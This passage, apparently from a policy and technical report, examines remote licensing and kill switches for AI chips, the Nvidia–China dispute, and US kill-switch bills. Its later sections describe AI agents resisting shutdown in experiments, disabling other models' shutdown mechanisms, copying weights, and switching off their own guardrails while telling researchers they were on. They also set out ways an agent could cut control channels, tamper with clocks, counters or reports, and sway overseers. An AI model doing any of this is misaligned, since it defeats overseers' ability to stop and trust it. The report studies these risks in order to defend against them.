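| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.1% |
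| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.9% |

Requiring three of five signatures does better in every column than relying on a single signer. Requiring all five would be safer still, but it would leave the chips without a working authority for about 18 days a year. Petrie's 2024 paper gives two-thirds of approved regulators as an example threshold, which would mean four out of five.

The figures are optimistic because signers rarely fail independently. If three of the five run their servers with the same cloud provider, one fault there can stop everything, and if all five use the same software, one flaw can let a thief into every signer. If two signers permanently withdrew from an agreement and the chips had the signers' keys built in, all three remaining signers would have to sign. Any one of them could then stop everything, and the time without an authority would rise to about 3%.

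Shared signing also multiplies the work. The million chips in Petrie's 2025 example need about 23,000 licenses a second, or 69,000 signatures a second if three regulators sign each one. No person can review requests at that rate, so the regulators' computers would have to sign automatically until somebody stopped them. An intruder who took over three of those computers could get licenses signed without persuading any official. With a few licenses per chip each month, as in the firmware design, officials could at least look at each data centre's request before they signed.

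Requiring three of five regulators to sign each permit protects against a captured signer, but it also slows down a stop. If two regulators discovered that a model was dangerous, the other three could keep renewing its permits. The designers could let any two regulators send a stop order that cancels current permits, while still requiring three to grant new ones. But then an attacker who captured two signers could keep switching the system off.

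### When the authority is coerced or mistaken

An authority can also do harm without any intruder. A government might order it to refuse permits to a foreign hospital, or to grant them to a favoured company that had failed its safety audit. Security against intruders doesn't prevent this, because the people carrying out the order are the ones authorised to hold the keys.

Having several signers helps only if no single government can give orders to three of them. Five agencies in one country are effectively one signer, even if their computers are separate.

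Mistakes are probably more common than coercion. The authority might delete a customer from its list or misread an audit. An expiring permit gives the customer time to object, at least two and a half days with the three-day licenses above, and a fallback level gives the customer longer. Neither helps much with a mistaken approval, which usually goes unreported because the customer who got it has no reason to complain.

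### The dispute over Nvidia's chips in China

China's government has accused Nvidia of selling chips that the United States may be able to track and switch off. The dispute began with American proposals to do this in future. In 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, was preparing a bill on chip smuggling. Reuters reported that it would have given the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring location checks. The bill also aimed to prevent smuggled chips from starting up, according to Lilly's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*.

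On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less advanced AI chip the company was selling in China. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked for explanations and supporting documents. The regulator pointed to US lawmakers' demands for tracking. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature.

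Even if that were true, it wouldn't show that the H20 contained either one. Lawmakers' demands and experts' opinions aren't evidence about a particular chip; somebody would have to examine its circuits and firmware. Beijing has more reason to be concerned about future chips, since American lawmakers had openly asked for tracking. A country that runs its hospitals and power grid on chips that need foreign permits gives a foreign government a way to stop them.

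Nvidia denied that its chips have kill switches and warned about single points of failure. It also pointed out that its processors are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and called a built-in switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It accepted optional software that the customer controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe function, which it considered different from a built-in switch.

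Part of this argument concerns secret back doors, but Petrie's proposal isn't one. Its design is public, and only the authority's keys need to stay secret. Nvidia's warning about single points of failure applies more directly, because one stolen or destroyed key could affect a whole generation of chips. Shared signing and batch keys partly address that warning, but they don't address the parking-brake comparison, which is about who should control a machine after its sale.

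After Nvidia's denial, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (12 August 2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The guidance came after the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on selling the chip to China. Security was probably not the only motive, since avoiding the H20 also helps Chinese chip makers, but the episode shows that suspicion of a kill switch can drive away a seller's customers whether or not the switch exists.

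Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that they want location checks, not kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says the text "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes, like the one in Huizenga's amendment, only avoids *requiring* them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes stronger protection in an earlier draft, which prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a study.

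In December 2025 news emerged that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that security specialists think such checks need not weaken the chip or expose customers' data. China's regulator had nevertheless asked Nvidia whether the features could give the United States access to secure systems. A location check differs technically from a kill switch because it only sends information out. But a buyer who doesn't trust the seller's software may see little difference, since a later update could change what it does.

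By the end of 2026 the dispute had moved closer to off-switches. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the Chip Security Act would let the authorities find a smuggled chip but not disable it. Foster intends to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require licenses for advanced chips. According to Infobae, each chip would have to verify its license before connecting, while ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* says the chip would have to verify it to operate at all. The difference matters during an outage, because under Infobae's version an unlicensed chip might still compute offline.

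Nvidia now has fewer sales in China to protect. In its latest earnings call it announced that it had stopped selling licensed H200 chips, the most advanced type it was allowed to ship there, and it has told investors to expect no revenue from China, as Eastland reports. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. If Foster's bill passed, buyers in other countries might raise the same objection as Beijing, since their chips would also need permission from an authority they don't control.

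Petrie suggests that outsiders could trust an off-switch only after a detailed investigation of its design, manufacture and keys, and that auditors could take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. These checks could show a buyer what the switch does, but not how its owner will use it. The 2025 paper leaves open who the authority should be, and mentions countries that have joined an international agreement. If China held one of five keys under a three-signature rule, Washington couldn't stop Chinese chips by itself, but three allied governments could by all refusing to sign. China could prevent that only by holding three keys, which would also let it license any chip it liked.

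## How a misbehaving AI system could interfere with the check

An AI agent that can run commands, change settings and send messages may be able to interfere with parts of the system that enforces its limit. Even without any fear of shutdown, an agent has a reason to do so if its objective rewards only finished work, because it scores worse whenever someone stops it halfway.

### What a system gains by cutting the channel

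Suppose an agent is ten hours from finishing a task. Finishing is worth 100 points by whatever measure the agent pursues, and stopping early is worth nothing. There is a 5% chance that the authority will stop it in that time, and cutting the control channel would cost the agent 2 points in effort and risk. If the system fails open, leaving the channel alone is worth 95 points on average and cutting it is worth 98. In general, cutting pays when

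qV > c,

where q is the chance of a stop, V is the value of finishing and c is the cost of cutting the channel.

If the system fails closed and each permit lasts ten minutes, an agent that cuts the channel stops within about ten minutes and never finishes its task. It scores −2 points instead of 95, so it has a strong reason to keep the connection working.

A long permit removes the agent's reason to leave the channel intact. If a three-day license has two days left, the agent can cut the channel, block any stop order and finish its ten-hour task before the license runs out. Cutting the channel is again worth 98 points, compared with 95 for leaving it intact, as if the system failed open. The permit therefore has to be shorter than the tasks the authority most needs to be able to interrupt.

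A misbehaving system could also gain from cutting the channel if the fallback level is too high. Suppose a model running on 10,000 chips drops to 2,000 when it loses contact, and the authority is about to lower its cap to 500. The model would keep 1,500 more chips than the authority intended if it cut the channel first. The fallback level should therefore be no higher than the cap the authority would set for a system it already suspected of misbehaving.

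Even with short permits and a low fallback level, the agent can gain in other ways. It could get its permits renewed by giving the authority a false account of its work, or tamper with the clock or counter that measures them. It could also influence the people who decide on renewals, or arrange for a copy to run on computers that the permit doesn't cover. If it persuaded the authority to be more lenient, and the chance of a stop fell from 5% to 1%, it would gain 4 points. Failing closed makes cutting the cable a bad alternative, but it doesn't create this incentive, because the agent would gain the same 4 points in a system that fails open.

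Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even a system that values human welfare can have an incentive to influence the people who can override it. Making them less likely to use the override need not harm anyone, and any harm to the few people who hold it would count for little in a total taken over everyone. If the goal adds up the welfare of ten million people and five regulators hold the override, those five make up one part in two million of the total. The argument applies only to a system that treats its goal as settled and expects nothing useful from correction, and Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such systems are. A system that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would lose that benefit by making them less likely to intervene.

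*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a more general result that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved. An agent whose preferences meet six conditions will reliably act to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will cause a shutdown if it prefers what happens after one. In a design that fails closed, the agent could cause a shutdown by cutting the channel.

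One of the six conditions is that the agent's preferences depend only on outcomes, not on whether it tampered with the button to reach them. If developers successfully trained a system to value not tampering in itself, the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Thorstad also objects to informal versions of the argument, because an agent may have several goals at once. Staying on might help it finish a task but conflict with a goal of respecting what people want, and the argument doesn't show which goal would prevail.

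### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would voluntarily leave its off switch alone. In the model, a robot tries to serve a human but is unsure what the human wants. It can act at once and bypass the human, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action's value to the human, U, may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

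A rational human lets the robot act only when U is positive. Compared with the better of its other two options, waiting therefore gains the robot

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. This is never negative. For example, suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth −500. Acting at once is worth 40 on average. Waiting is worth 90, because the human blocks the plan when it is bad.

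The result depends on the robot being uncertain and the human being competent. In this example, waiting is still better as long as the human makes the wrong choice less than about 36% of the time. If the robot were 99.9% sure that the plan was good, the human could be wrong only 0.5% of the time. A robot that was completely certain would defer only to a human who never made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

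They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C).

Here π′ is how quickly the human's chance of consenting rises with the value of the action, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's judgement. The second is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, an event that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to a lightning strike.

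When a permit lapses because a digger cut a cable, the outage, like a lightning strike, is unrelated to the value of the robot's plan, so the first term is zero and only the loss remains. A robot that willingly left a human's switch alone could therefore still have a reason to store up permits or find a way around an outage. In the example, a 5% chance that an outage stops the robot before it acts would lower its expected score by 4.5 points of the 90. A second cable or a longer grace period would reduce this loss, because a larger share of the stops would then come from a person's decision.

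Making a robot less certain than its evidence justifies also makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The model assumes that the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, allowed any belief and any pattern of human error, and proved that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models players who see only part of the situation. This is closer to the situation of a remote authority, which depends on reports from a distant site.

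### Keeping the check out of the system's reach

A remote limit depends on five things at the site, and a system that controlled any one of them could weaken the limit.

| Part of the check | Effect if the system controls it |
|---|---|
| Control channel | Stop orders may not arrive |
| Clock | A time permit may last longer than the authority intended |
| Counter | Some work may go unrecorded, so a work permit no longer limits it |
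| Permit verification | The system may run without a valid permit |
| Reports to the authority | The authority may renew a permit on false information |

All five need protection. If the system can turn off the software that reads the clock, an accurate clock doesn't help, and even perfect verification is useless when the authority grants every permit because of a false report. The accounts, keys and tools that an agent uses for its work should therefore give it no way to change any of the five, or the software that updates and restarts them.

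The permit check for a hosted model should run on a separate machine, under an account that the model can't use. (The chip designs go further and build the check into the circuits.) This separation doesn't depend on the system's motive, so it also protects the limit from an agent that deletes a usage log to free up disk space.

An incident at OpenAI shows how a model's ordinary permissions can matter when it is due to be shut down. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an external job to restart itself, but abandoned the idea. Instead it saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it updated its own configuration and moved itself to the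 new environment.

Marcus Williams, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that the model's behavior wasn't misalignment, but that a model preparing for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. The model told the researcher what was happening, and the researcher presumably wanted the work to continue. But an agent that can schedule outside jobs and move itself between machines already has some control over whether it keeps running. An operator who wanted a reliable remote limit would have to remove those permissions or also apply the permit check to any machine the agent moves to.

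The authority also needs measurements that don't come from the AI system. Collins's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have switched off their own safeguards and then told researchers the safeguards were still on.

The rule is hard to follow when an agent's job is to maintain the infrastructure. For example, an agent that manages a data centre's network controls the channel that carries the permits. The operator could send permits over a separate link that the agent can't configure, or require a person to approve any change to the shared link. If a company uses AI to write its software, people should review any changes to the enforcement point's code.

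Most systems have to communicate with their users, so permissions can't prevent a system from persuading people. But the authority can give renewal decisions to staff who don't work with the system, and require several of them to sign each renewal.

### Experiments with a local shutdown

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials to test whether thirteen language models would interfere with a shutdown. Each model worked through a list of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a message saying that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model prevented the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

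OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it, according to Thorstad's summary. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The table shows how much Grok 4's rate varied with the wording, using figures from Thorstad and from News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

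| Instruction to Grok 4 | Trials with resistance |
|---|---|
| None about shutdown | 93% |
| Allow shutdown (in the user's message) | 72% |
| Allow shutdown even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over literally any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow shutdown (in the system prompt) | 97% |

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user writes to it, so an operator would naturally put a shutdown rule there. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models consistently obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt. The maximum of 97% came from one model in one setup, and most of the thirteen models resisted much less.

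Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, from February 2026, also reports a physical version of the test, in which a language model controlled a robot dog and had the task of patrolling a room. The room contained a large red button that would shut the robot down. When the model saw a person press it, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate in simulation, but not to zero. With only ten trials, the result for the real robot is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

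A model might also interfere with another model's shutdown. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that computer scientists at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven models for this. Each model had to evaluate a second model or manage its files at a fictional company, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the second model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to protect the second model.

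All seven models did so in some trials. In 99.7% of trials, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. It also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present, but in only 1% when it was alone. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do the work.

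Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that her team didn't know why the models did this. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training. Whatever the reason, the separation rule should cover every AI system that works alongside the limited one. If a second model monitors the first or handles its permits, a favourable report from that model shouldn't be enough to renew a permit.

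### The dispute over unclear instructions

A model that keeps working after a shutdown warning may simply have misunderstood what its user wanted. Google DeepMind researchers proposed this explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, after recreating the maths test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, which counted a model as non-compliant unless it immediately requested the next problem, even if it complied after looking around the computer.

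By that measure, Gemini complied in 7% of trials when it had no instruction about shutdown and in 84% when the user told it to allow shutdown. The researchers then told it that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that it should keep requesting problems even if doing so triggered a shutdown. Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials. Compliance stayed at 100% when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced with a newer one. Under the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, also complied in all 500 trials each.

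In a further test, the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. A strong drive to keep running should have appeared there too, so this result suggests that the unfinished task caused the non-compliance in the other trials. Gemini's written reasoning also indicated confusion. In 33% of its non-compliant trials without an instruction, it suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. It did so in 89% of the smaller number of non-compliant trials with a warning in advance.

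Google DeepMind concludes that the maths test is evidence of a risk of accidents, but only weak evidence that models try to preserve themselves. It doesn't claim that its instructions would work elsewhere. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or up to about 30 failures if 10,000 agents received a stop order.

Schlatter and colleagues had also tried clearer instructions, and some models still resisted. They answered that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation", according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. They think the most likely cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results and so may teach models to put completing a task ahead of following instructions. They also found more resistance when a model learned that it would "never run again", as TRT World's *Advanced AI models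 show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports. The DeepMind result with the wiped model conflicts with this finding, but the instructions in that test were clearer about priority.

The difference in instructions seems to explain much of the disagreement. Palisade's clarified prompts also worked less well than DeepMind's when the DeepMind researchers ran them in their own version of the test. In BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a participant in a one-week project ran Palisade's published code on o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 trials, compared with 23.4% of about 1,000 in the original. With instructions in DeepMind's style, it resisted in none of 100. This supports both experimental results, though only for one model and with small samples.

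A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the ambiguity explanation misses the point, because any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off. A model that resists shutdown to finish its maths problems is, on this view, already following the reasoning that worries researchers. The commenter added that clear instructions suppress one result of that reasoning, but a developer can't list all the others in advance. One of the researchers replied that resistance tied to a task the user has set is much easier to control than a goal the model carries from task to task.

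The reason an agent disables a permit check matters less for enforcing a remote limit than for predicting future models' goals. The limit fails whether the agent misread its instructions or acted to avoid being shut down. Clear instructions take little effort and are worth having, but they have to work on every run, whereas the separation rule still applies when a model misreads them.

Thorstad points out that none of the maths trials involved serious harm, that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and that one task is a weak basis for a general conclusion. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments add other tasks and models, but they have a similar weakness because they were set in a fictional company. Google DeepMind research from March 2026, which Kahn also describes, found that earlier examples of scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts stopped stressing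 the importance of the goal. Song says her team's prompts contained no such language.

### Signed stop requests and newer models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents working on software tasks and observed how each model responded. The model could ask for a check of the request's digital signature before choosing to stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or carry on working.

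Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming problems, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks. Its last column comes from a separate test without signatures, in which the researchers hid a false stop request in a file or database result, and a model made an error if it stopped.

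| Model | Ignored or refused a genuine request, signature check available | Same, no signature check | Stopped by a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

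Without signatures, the models that most readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey false ones. A signature check reduces the first error for most models and should make the second easier to avoid. Grok 4.6 did far better here than Grok 4 did in the maths test, but the tasks and measures are too different to show how much the newer model has improved.

Some models kept working after they confirmed the signature. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after a successful check. A few of these may be mistakes more than resistance, because in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses from those sessions, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. In others, the model gave unfinished work as its reason for not stopping.

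An authority can't rely on a model's response to show that it won't stop. In the runs without a signature check, 77% of the non-compliant responses contained neither a refusal nor a request for delay; the model continued or gave no usable answer. The enforcement point therefore has to measure whether the chips are still working, regardless of the model's reply.

Without the signature check, the request that models ignored most often was one to stop that cited 95% use of their token budget. They failed to comply with it 20.6% of the time on the programming problems and 31.1% on the command-line tasks. Kimi K3 responded to one such warning by planning to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. If an enforcement point warns an agent that its permit is about to expire, the agent may speed up in the same way, so a time permit should also limit how much work the agent can do.

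A separate enforcement point wouldn't depend on the model's own decision to stop, so these percentages are best read as how often the authority would have to fall back on one. At GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of 0.3%, a stop request to 10,000 agents would leave about 30 running, and at Qwen's rate about 1,170.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge limits to their method. They blocked the models' commands, so a reply agreeing to stop doesn't prove that a process ended. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request would score as fully compliant. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models judged how likely each transcript was to be a test. They gave the command-line transcripts an average probability of 97.5% and the developer sessions 79%, about the same as transcripts of real use.

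### The untested case: a permit and a broken channel

In the maths and robot experiments, the shutdown mechanism was a script or a button close to the model. In ShutdownMod, the shutdown request arrived in the conversation. None of these experiments gave a model a permit from a remote authority and then cut the connection, and Biyani and colleagues mention no such test in their review of earlier work. The results therefore don't show whether a model would accept that its permit had lapsed or treat the outage as another obstacle to finishing its task.

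The off-switch game suggests that the second response is possible even in a model that obeys people, because an outage doesn't reflect anyone's decision. Researchers could compare a refusal with an outage directly by giving a model a long task under a dummy permit in an isolated environment. In some trials the authority would refuse to renew the permit, and in others the channel would fail by accident. In half the trials of each kind, researchers would tell the model which had happened.

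They would repeat this for a system that fails open, one that stops and one that drops to a fallback level. In each case they would record any attempt to change the channel, clock, counter, verification or reports, to influence the authority's staff or to continue the task elsewhere. If a model made no such attempt in about 3,000 trials of one condition, they could conclude with 95% confidence that its rate of attempts in that condition was below 0.1%.

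## What laws and proposed laws require

When Congress took up AI shutdown in July 2026, US law did not require developers to be able to switch off their most powerful models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) gives this as a reason for the AI Kill Switch Act, one of several bills that followed the attack on Hugging Face. None had become law by early December.

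When a government orders a company to stop a model, the company has to pass that order to its machines over the control channel. A network fault rarely keeps the government's order from reaching the company for long, because officials can repeat it by phone, by email or in person. The company's command to its machines can fail in all the ways that earlier sections describe, but lawmakers have written mostly about the government's order to the company.

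### A shutdown by letter

The US government has already stopped an AI service without having a technical means of shutting it down itself. In June 2026, its export control order restricting foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to disable Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone (see the first section). According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the government acted because of the models' hacking abilities, and the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" because it had no better legal authority.

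Export law controls who may receive a technology, so the order distinguished between users by nationality. Anthropic's access controls could not do this, so Americans also lost the service, although the order didn't cover them. To cut off only the users the order covered, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality before the order arrived.

A system that needs permits stops when the authority sends no more of them, but a legal shutdown order normally stays in force until somebody withdraws it or its end date passes, so a government that does nothing prolongs the shutdown.

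### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 90 days to write rules for the largest AI companies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the bill partly in response to the June order. The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

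Each company would have to be able to

- stop inference, the process by which a trained model answers requests,
- end users' access to the system,
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk, and
- shut the system down.

These are all kill switches, differing in scope, and none is a capacity cap. Caps appear in a separate list of measures that DHS must *consider* requiring, including slowing the rate of inference, limiting user access, reducing the computing power allocated to the system, and disabling a single capability. Lieu's office and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* both describe the ability to throttle a system as a requirement, but the text lets DHS decide whether to require it. If DHS left it out, a company might have to stop all 10,000 chips in the running example when a cut to 2,000 would have been enough.

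DHS could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
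- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

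Fines can reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Even the smaller fine would exceed the roughly $1.4 million a day that a company that only just qualifies earns from its system. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the system would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines at the higher rate. DHS could also refer such a company to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to compel it to comply.

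### Testing and late reports

The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (simulated attacks to find a system's flaws) or "other structured testing". This lets a company rehearse a shutdown without reporting it as an emergency. But it may also exclude the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

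Lieu's office says the bill addresses that incident. The bill's text gives this some support, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running. The revenue test is a bigger obstacle. An unreleased model has earned nothing, and if DHS applied the test to each model separately, a new model might not be covered until the year after it earned its first $500 million.

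The bill also allows a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI recognised on 20 July that its agents were responsible for an attack that began on 11 July, so under the bill it could have waited until 4 August to tell DHS, 24 days after the attack began. That is far longer than any of the network outages in the earlier sections.

### When the order can't get through

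The bill as introduced doesn't specify whether a system should stop or keep running when it loses its connection. It requires a "technical capability" to stop the system but doesn't require that capability to work during an outage. A company would probably comply whether its model runs until a stop order arrives or needs a fresh permit every ten minutes to keep running.

A clause on minor faults weakens the requirement further. The bill doesn't count a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If DHS orders a shutdown on the day the cable to a data centre fails, and the model keeps running for the three weeks it takes to repair the cable, the company could argue that it broke no rule. DHS could answer that sending an engineer to the building was practicable, but the bill doesn't require the company to have anyone close enough to go. The 30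 days also start only when the company discovers the defect, so a company that never tests its channel has longer to fix it.

The duty to confirm gives companies some reason to use expiring permits. With ten-minute permits, a company could tell DHS within 11 minutes that even chips it could not contact had stopped, unless somebody had tampered with them. If it relied on stop orders alone, it could not honestly confirm this until it had restored contact or inspected the site. DHS faces the same problem if it verifies the shutdown using operating data, which would come over the broken connection, but not if it inspects the site.

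Sabotage of the channel counts as an incident only in some cases. A person who unplugs the cable to block a shutdown order is interfering with a lawful instruction, but a person who unplugs it a day before the order is not, because there is no instruction yet. An AI system that did the same would probably fall under the bill's definition of a loss of control, which includes subverting a shutdown mechanism. The text doesn't make clear whether "interference" has to be deliberate, so an accidental cut may or may not count.

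Even where the clause applies, it only lets DHS issue another order to the same company. DHS could not use this power to make a network provider or an electric utility disconnect the site, so the bill does not go beyond the third of the six steps in the Brown University white paper.

Under the bill, a company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, and DHS has five days to decide. If DHS doesn't answer in that time, the request fails. The order stays in force during the review, and the bill sets no end date for it.

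The bill leaves the details of the shutdown capability to DHS rules, so DHS could fill the gap about lost connections without an amendment from Congress. DHS would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. The compulsory rules would be due three months earlier, so companies might have to build their switches before seeing the standards.

### Other proposals in Congress

The other bills differ mainly in who decides whether to stop an AI system. The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave the decision to the companies, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). ITPro reports that Tom Kean Jr, also a Republican, introduced a separate House bill with the same name on 24 September. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a power over AI development,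 according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Two further proposals deal with the AI systems themselves. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) says that most organisations can't tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their networks or who built them. A ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would cover systems that can subvert shutdown commands, according to Sanders's office. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the bill includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison and is unlikely to pass.

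| Proposal | What it would do about stopping AI | Who decides on a stop | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make large companies able to stop their systems | The company, or DHS in an emergency | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States | The company | Senate blocked a fast-track attempt on 16 September |
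| FRONTIER Act | Allow the government to suspend or restrict a company's AI development | The commerce secretary, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A sponsor outlined changes on 19 November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have NIST develop ways to find and control agents | Each organisation, on its own network | Sponsors introduced it on 15 September |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands | Congress, in advance | Sponsors unveiled it on 23 September |

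The FRONTIER Act could have applied more directly to the Hugging Face attack, because it covers development as well as released products. It would also let the commerce secretary act before any harm occurred. The Kill Switch Act requires an incident first, although some qualifying incidents, such as a system subverting its monitoring, need not have hurt anyone.

Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. He wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. His chances may be better in the new Congress, where his party will control both chambers. House Democrats also elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, Broadband Breakfast reports. But Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear,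 and that the states may move faster.

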